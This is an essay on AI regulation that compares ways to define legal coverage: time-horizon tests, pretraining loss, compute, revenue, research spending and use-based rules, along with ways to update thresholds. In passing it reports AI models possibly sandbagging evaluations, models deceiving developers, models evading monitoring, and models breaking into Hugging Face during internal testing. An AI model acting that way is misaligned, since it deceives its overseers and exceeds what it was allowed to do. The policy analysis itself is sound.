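METR's results over time show what would have happened to a legal threshold based on time horizons. The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Estimated horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
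| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Suppose that in early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, a legislature had decided to cover any model with a horizon of at least eight hours, a full working day. That threshold would have seemed cautiously high. By November, the range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from below eight hours to above it. So did the range for Opus 4.6 three months later, although its best estimate was well above eight hours. The developer and the regulator could have disagreed about whether the law covered either model, and the test would not have settled the dispute.

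The range widened because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its January 2026 collection had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From then on, regulators would have had no working test for a 24-hour threshold. An eight-hour threshold would have covered each new leading model without distinguishing between them.

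METR's repairs would also have caused a legal problem. When it replaced its earlier collection of 170 tasks with the January one, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. A law with a three-hour threshold would therefore have begun to cover GPT-5, even though the model had not changed. A statute can prevent this by specifying one version of the test, but then it can't use later, better versions.

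METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a threshold eight times as high would have lasted only about 13 months longer.

In November 2026 METR published a new set of results with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one of the new open-ended tasks, models designed evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks leave room for higher scores, but the scores depend on human judgment, which a company could dispute in court more easily than a program's count of correct answers.

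### Why one model can get different scores

Evaluators test a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results of each step back to it. METR tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. It then runs each task six times, checks whether the model had a large enough token budget, and has people review any run in which the model may have cheated. The process usually takes at least a week or two.

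Changing the software around a model can change its test results. On the same 170 tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 94 minutes for o3 with its old testing system and 78 minutes with the new one. The difference in o3's success rate was statistically significant, but for most of the models METR compared, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Extra inference compute can have a much larger effect. In the software-repair experiment, repeated attempts more than tripled one model's success rate.

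A legal test of a model's capabilities has to specify the tools, prompts and budget, and its result can still go out of date after release. Users may write a better scaffold for the same weights that lets the model do things the regulator's test missed. An evaluator that puts little effort into setting up the test also tends to get a low score, so a developer that wants to stay outside the law's scope has a reason to test badly.

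Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how, before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and judged such underperformance unlikely.

A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may just have lacked a tool or enough attempts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, argued in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill their intended role in governance plans. A statute that covers only models with a proven ability will miss many that have the ability but did badly in the test. It could instead cover any model whose developer cannot rule the ability out, but it would then include some harmless ones.

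### How developers have revised their own thresholds

The leading developers have already faced this choice. Their safety frameworks name abilities that would pose unacceptable risks without stronger safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. These are absolute tests, and at first developers could release a model after showing that it clearly lacked these abilities.

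In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these safeguards, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies kept their definitions of the dangerous ability at that point, but treated uncertainty about whether a model had it as enough reason to apply the safeguards.

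Anthropic had another threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability, and Anthropic relied partly on asking its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold that depends on the pace of research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if automation by AI is plausibly the cause. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did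 not take part in its investigation of the company, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

A threshold like this does not saturate, because no fixed set of tasks limits it. But a change in speed is hard to attribute to one cause. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and concluded that AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, suggests instead that Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain that OpenAI had in 2024. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused it. If this explanation is right, Anthropic has met the first condition but perhaps not the second.

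Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. A regulator with a legal right to the records could avoid that problem, but the company's competitors and the public would still have to trust the regulator's findings.

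### What pretraining loss measures

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure that needs no tasks at all. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. Repeating this for N tokens, with p for the probability of the correct token each time, gives

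loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a very short text probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, so the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures are better. Since each determines the other, people use the two names almost interchangeably, and OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity".

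OpenAI measured its models on a part of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 percent to 47 percent. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

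### The case for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan describes the proposal as a set of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to pass the next limit until it had reached a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. The limits would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same number to decide which models a law covers.

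Loss has two advantages over the measures in existing laws. It reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so an efficient developer like Anthropic could not train a leading model and avoid regulation by using fewer operations. It has also stayed informative while benchmarks saturated, because even the best models are far from predicting every token. Kaplan has several objections to the proposal but still considers loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute".

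OpenAI's figures also gave outsiders a new way to measure the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published, leaving out the one for an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one. The new rate leaves regulators little time to react when a developer approaches a limit.

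The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once, starting in about March 2026. If so, much of the line's steepness comes from OpenAI catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data.

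Capability indices do not show the same break. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which could explain the discrepancy. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. The opposite discrepancy appeared earlier. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously. A regulator watching only the loss would have seen very little change until 2026.

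### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures behind it, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

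GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. A law covering models with a loss below 0.89 would have included GPT-4.5 but missed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the public index from its loss and release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the best open models' overall rate of improvement. At that rate, models just outside a fixed legal line would gain about 14 points in two years, as much as the frontier gained between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Ivanov is unsure whether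 the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit made developers focus entirely on other kinds of training.

In the same study, Ivanov's results on web pages and other text were similar to those on code, which gives some support to OpenAI's choice of test. Critics had objected that a test on code exaggerates the progress of newer models because they train more on code.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can manipulate a model's loss. Under a limit, a developer would want the loss to look worse than it should, which is easier than making it look better. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler change would also work. If a model gave the correct token a probability of one in a million instead of 50 percent, once in every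 hundred tokens, its loss would rise by 0.13. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then have a loss of 0.89, close to GPT-4's figure, and later training could reverse the change. Kaplan says that developers can manipulate a capability index too, but that doing so is harder.

Honest developers can also report loss figures that aren't comparable. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of their curves. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.90 each, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a loss of 1.05 each. The second model has a higher loss per token, but its total loss for the passage is 210, compared with 225 for the first, so it predicted the text better. A law would have to specify loss per character on a shared text, and the text would have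 to stay secret, because once developers could train on it, a low loss would show only that a model had memorized it.

Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, agrees that more reinforcement learning reliably worsens alignment, the fit between a model's behavior and what its developers intend, but thinks Kaplan relies too heavily on the test scores used to show this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that developers could also use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods. The incentive would be weaker if loss only determined who had to publish a safety framework, since paperwork is a much smaller burden on a developer than a halt to pretraining.

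Anthropic proposes to track several measures, including a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A statute that used several measures would need a rule for combining them. If it covered only models that exceeded every limit, a developer could avoid it by keeping one measure under its limit, as Nvidia did with the connection speed of the A800 chip. If it covered models that exceeded any one limit, a developer that inflated its model's loss would still have to stay under the limit on the capability index, but the law would also cover more harmless models.

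## Defining coverage by the developer or by the use

Compute, benchmark scores and pretraining loss all measure a model, and technical progress or deliberate manipulation can undermine each measure. A law can avoid measuring models by covering companies of a certain size or particular uses of AI. California already uses company size as a second condition in SB 53, and bills introduced there on December 7, 2026 would rely on it more heavily. Rules on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending usually depend on how a system is used.

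### Four classes of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, sorts the possible thresholds for general-purpose models into four classes.

| Class | Example for AI | Example from another field | When the developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Employees or revenue | US firms with at most 10 employees need not keep some injury records | Before training |
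| Cost | Training compute or its price | US plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant, need a permit | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties | After release |

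The impact class covers the kind of use as well as the amount, so it includes a rule about AI in hiring or criminal justice.

The timing in the last column limits what a law can require. If coverage depends on the number of users, a developer learns only after release that it is covered, which is too late to take precautions with the training data. Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether people agree on how to measure a quantity and whether outsiders can check it. Revenue does well on both criteria because accountants already audit it.

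They mainly advise choosing the class that matches the law's purpose. Revenue or staff numbers suit a law meant to spare startups, while test results suit one meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability.

### The argument for regulating companies

In their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball has since moved to OpenAI, as Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, and the proposal would cover that company.

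Their central premise is that much of the risk comes from what a company does, not from the properties of any one model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire a saboteur because it vets applicants poorly. Some models may also be dangerous only in combination. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent that lacks information about making pathogens, and a much weaker model that has it. A regulator that examined them one at a time might approve both.

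Ball and Ramakrishnan compare how US law treats drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one by one, because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. With banks, regulators supervise the bank itself, because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer resembles the bank, because it keeps changing its models and safeguards after release.

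Regulating the company also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and leaves large developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report regularly on major new abilities in any of their models. They also criticize capability tests for giving companies a reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, a problem that a test based on size does not have.

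Their other premise is that the leading companies and their spending change far more slowly than models do. This seems right about the companies, but not about their spending. Anthropic's spending has grown so fast that a threshold of $1 billion a year might well have missed the company in 2023, when it was already a leading developer. If other companies' budgets also grow quickly, the same threshold will eventually cover firms far behind the frontier. Legislators would have to revise it too, although they can follow budgets more easily than benchmarks.

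### What the revenue line in SB 53 adds

SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Lawmakers raised this threshold from $100 million to address opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law's text in AGORA divides the main duties as follows.

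| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model on release, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments on release | No | Yes |
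| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |

The revenue line only divides developers that have already crossed the compute line. A retailer with $100 billion in sales has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model. An AI company with the same sales also has no duties if it trains each of its models with 9 × 10^25 operations. The revenue line therefore reduces the burden on small developers but does not extend the law to capable models trained below the compute line.

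Revenue is also a poor guide to what a company can afford to build, because investors can fund years of research before the company sells anything. The AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have only the lighter duties.

### Research spending and the December bills

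A test based on research spending would cover such a laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending covers a new company before it has a financial record.

Two of the California bills use spending tests. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarizes AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz reports in *RTFB* (2026) that AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. State senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would slow AI research at the largest companies.

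| | SB 53 | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line for a frontier model | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Company line for the strictest duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year on frontier AI research | More than $1 billion in 12 months on frontier AI research |
| Examples of the strictest duties | Safety framework, risk summaries | Evaluators assigned by the state and embedded in the company | Cap on the share of compute used for frontier research |

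Both bills could change considerably before a vote. The draft Great American AI Act would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposals.

David Sacks feared that a lower compute threshold would cover small firms, and AB 1 would cover some. A company that spends $20 million a year on research could afford to train a model above the new threshold. It would then have the duties that apply to every frontier developer, but not the strictest duties.

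SB 27 resembles a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, in which training one model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under the law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, found in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that the bill still relies heavily on the compute threshold. Only research spending on models trained with more than 10^25 operations counts toward the $1 billion, so a company might avoid the cap by shifting its research to smaller models.

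A waiting period in the bill has the same weakness. For a time after a frontier model's weights last changed, the company could not use the model to automate its own AI research. But a model trained with slightly fewer than 10^25 operations would be exempt. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model just under the threshold to outperform older, larger models whose waiting period is over. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

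### Small firms, corporate structures and open weights

Bommasani and colleagues advised against generic developer thresholds. They gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. They also noted that even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by measures such as staff numbers. Such thresholds can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

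Counting only spending on AI research avoids covering huge companies that do little of it, but a small company with good methods might still develop a powerful model while spending far less than $1 billion. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, though its total research budget was certainly much larger.

California's legislature still used a revenue threshold in SB 53, a law meant to carry out the report's recommendations. This is compatible with the report, because SB 53 uses revenue to spare small firms, a purpose for which Bommasani and colleagues consider it suitable. Using revenue to identify dangerous models would be a mistake.

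A company could also try to divide its research among several subsidiaries, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. SB 53 adds together the revenue of all companies under common control.

Cooperation between companies with no common owner is harder to deal with. Lifland and colleagues warn that startups could use a large developer's models to do AI research outside SB 27's limits, and that the developer might then obtain the results.

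The comparison with banks is weaker for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and repair the model's safeguards. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer cannot see it. A law on large developers can require tests before publication, but it does not cover the thousands of people and small firms who may use the model afterward.

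Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, and that they have no "very good answer" for systems behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favor large investments in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. The legislature made a similar concession in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require another law.

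### Rules that depend on the use

Supporters of use-based rules point to harms that have little to do with a system's size. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after facial recognition software matched the wrong person. Neither system was close to a frontier model, and a law limited to companies with $1 billion research budgets would have covered neither.

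A use-based rule applies to the decision, whatever produces it. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article does not mention AI, so new techniques do not make it obsolete. The first draft of the AI Act similarly sorted systems by intended purpose.

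Such a rule has to specify what counts as a decision. Schufa, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Under Schufa's interpretation, companies could have avoided the rule by splitting one decision between two firms.

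Broad wording creates the opposite problem. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs or to services such as insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it could have covered advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, or using a language model to help write it. Their example is a small business, although they also say that the bill exempted small businesses that only used AI. A large employer would still have faced the same uncertainty.

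New York City's law on hiring software is narrower. Employers must publish bias audits of tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, but they decide for themselves whether their tools do so. Wright and colleagues (2024, cited in Bommasani and colleagues) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Outsiders can't tell whether the others broke the law or had no tool that it covered. Under both laws, coverage depends on how much a tool contributes to a decision, which is hard to define.

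Use-based rules also place duties on far more companies than a law on frontier developers does. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that businesses would avoid useful software, or let only senior managers decide how to use it. These burdens are easier to justify for a tool that rejects loan applications than for one that drafts advertisements.

### Dangers that arise before a product has a use

Some dangers appear before customers can use a product. A model might learn during training to deceive its developers, and a company that later buys access to it would have little chance of noticing. OpenAI was evaluating models internally when they broke into Hugging Face. A law on AI in hiring, lending or welfare would not have applied, because nobody was using the models for those purposes.

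Legislators could write use-based rules for how developers use their own models internally. SB 27's waiting period, for example, restricts the use of a new model to automate AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a similar rule could cover a developer that used its own model to trade on financial markets. But legislators would have to anticipate each use, and they are unlikely to foresee everything a company might try with a model that can do most office work.

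### A small company with a distilled model

Suppose a company with 30 employees, $10 million in revenue and a research budget of $5 million starts from an open model with 30 billion parameters. It trains the model further on 10 billion tokens written by a leading developer's far more capable model, and sells the result as a tool that writes meeting minutes and automates spreadsheets. The training text contains a lot of programming, and the resulting model can also break into poorly defended computer networks. DeepSeek used a similar method in January 2025 to improve smaller open models with about 800,000 samples from its R1 model.

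The extra training takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^21 operations, which costs about $1,200 at Clark's prices. If the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token, generating the text takes another 2 × 10^22 operations.

| Coverage test | Does it cover the small company? |
|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 or 10^26 | No, its work is hundreds of times below either line |
| Absolute test for hacking ability | Yes, if somebody runs the test |
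| Revenue above $500 million | No |
| Research spending above $100 million or $1 billion | No |
| Rule on automated decisions about people | No, unless a customer uses the tool for such decisions |

If a customer used the tool to rank job applicants, a use-based rule would apply. But it would probably require a check for discrimination, which would not reveal that the model can break into networks. Hacking is already a crime, but prosecutors can act only after someone has attempted it.

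The teacher's developer is probably large enough for a company-based law to cover. Legislators could require the developer to watch for customers who collect its model's output in bulk, although 10 billion tokens may not stand out among the orders of large business customers. If the teacher were an open-weight model, the small company could run it privately, and the teacher's developer would have no customer activity to monitor.

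Only the capability test covers the student, and it works only if somebody has a reason to test office software for hacking ability. Requiring every software firm to run the test would be far too broad. A narrower rule could require it only of companies that train on the output of a model known to have that ability. The small company knows which model it used, and the teacher's developer could publish its own test results. New York's original distillation rule was similar, but its cost condition would have exempted this company. The company could still hide the source of its training text, especially if the terms of service forbade training on the teacher's output.

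## How a legal definition can be kept current

Every kind of coverage test can go out of date, so a law needs a way to change its test. Governments have tried several methods, which differ most in what happens if nobody acts. That difference matters because legislatures and agencies often leave rules unchanged.

| Method | Example | Can it replace the measure as well as the number? | If nobody acts |
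|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by the legislature | California's AB 1 | Yes | The old test stays |
| Delegated power | Article 51(3) of the AI Act | Partly | The old number stays |
| Duty to review | SB 53's annual report | It can only recommend | The old test stays |
| Self-adjusting line | The 2025 US control on model weights | No | The line moves anyway |
| Outside standard | SB 53's clause on federal reporting rules | Yes, if the standard's authors do | The last approved version stays |
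| Expiry date | The US Export Administration Act | No | The law lapses |
| Official discretion | US handling of advanced models in 2026 | Yes | Nothing is covered |

### Amendment by the legislature

A legislature can change anything in a statute, and voters can hold its members responsible for the result. California is trying to amend SB 53 less than a year after it took effect. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on September 18, gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. It specifically directed the agency to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

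The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends broader incident reporting, and the Governor of California also lists a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and SB 27 implement the report's recommendations and in some places go further. AB 1 would change three definitions in SB 53:

- A frontier model would be one trained with more than 10^25 operations, down from 10^26.
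- A catastrophic risk would be a risk of one death or serious injury, where SB 53 requires more than 50, and the term would also cover recursive self-improvement.
- Reportable incidents would include loss of control of the kind seen in the Hugging Face hack.

Only the new compute threshold would change which companies the law covers. The new definition of catastrophic risk would widen what those companies' safety plans must address, but it might not have made the Hugging Face hack reportable, because nobody was hurt. The bill therefore adds a new category of incident.

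Even with a threshold of one injury, most accidents will stay outside the definition if AB 1 keeps SB 53's limits on how the harm occurs. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model causes the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

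AB 1 was one of 21 AI bills introduced on the first day of the session (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026), and none can move forward before January. AB 1 has strong support. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, wants the law to cover more companies, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

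Even so, a California statute passed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect sooner. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in January 2028 will be about as capable as one trained with 7 × 10^25 in December 2026. The new threshold would therefore lose most of its advantage over the old one before it took effect.

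Definitions are also hard to agree on. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope may seem small but have often held up legislation. An amendment can also narrow a law as well as widen it. New York, for example, removed its rule on distilled models three months after the governor signed the original act.

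### The EU's power to change the threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the thresholds for systemic risk when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, but it cannot rewrite the definition of high-impact capabilities, which is in a different article.

To replace 10^25 with another figure, the Commission would go through these steps:

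1. It drafts a delegated act with the new figure.
2. It consults experts appointed by the member states, and normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council at the same time.
4. Either of them can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament, or a qualified majority of national governments in the Council.
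5. If neither objects, the act enters into force and the new figure applies.

The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the whole power at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

The period for objections lasts three to six months. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. A new European threshold would therefore be slightly out of date when it took effect, but much less so than a new Californian one.

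A power to amend may go unused. The EU's threshold was still 10^25 when the Center for Data Innovation surveyed frontier laws in late August 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, the compute needed to match a given model had fallen about 36-fold in those two years.

Updating the threshold is difficult partly because Article 51(3) does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Of the two reasons it lists for a change, better algorithms justify a lower threshold, while more efficient hardware justifies a higher one because it pushes ordinary models above the current level. Companies would lobby the Commission on that choice. The Commission can postpone the decision because it can also designate individual models below the threshold and exempt individual models above it.

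### A review that can only recommend

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, its page on this duty, sets out what it must take into account:

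- thresholds in international standards and federal law
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and governments
- whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three items on the list favor compute or spending over capability, which a developer cannot measure before training. The list does not include how closely a measure tracks danger, and Weil and colleagues thought compute tracked it less closely than a direct test would. The department can still consider danger, because its recommendations must serve the law's purposes.

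The statute also directs the department to keep the term "frontier model" for models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This favors raising the threshold as the leading models advance, and gives the department little reason to recommend covering models with a dangerous ability once smaller developers can afford to build them. The department must also align its recommendation with any federal definition, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act with its threshold of 10^26, the department would have a legal reason to recommend leaving California's threshold unchanged.

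The department accepted comments on the first review only until June 1, 2026, a month before the models' break-in at Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its models had used. Commenters therefore could not mention either event, but the department may consider both because it has to assess recent evidence.

An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns and replaced it with the annual report.

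One reason to start with a review is the "evidence dilemma" that Singer and colleagues describe in *Trust but Verify*: rules made too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime, through published safety frameworks and incident reports, and the annual report gives the state a regular occasion to use it. But the evidence comes mainly from developers above the threshold, so it will reveal little about capable models below it.

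A review is more effective if its result applies by default. Congress used this method to close military bases, which its members had resisted because the bases employed their constituents. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of closures. Once the President had approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting all of them. A legislature could treat a recommended compute threshold the same way, so that it would take effect unless the legislature rejected it.

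### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A statute can also tie its threshold to a quantity that changes with the technology. The simplest formula makes it a fixed share of the largest training run so far:

threshold = k × (operations in the largest training run)

Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year used k = 0.1. Suppose today's largest run used 10^26 operations and produced the best model. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves sixfold, the threshold moves as follows.

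| Years from now | Largest run | Threshold at k = 0.1 | Compute needed to match today's best model | Does the law cover a new model that good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No |

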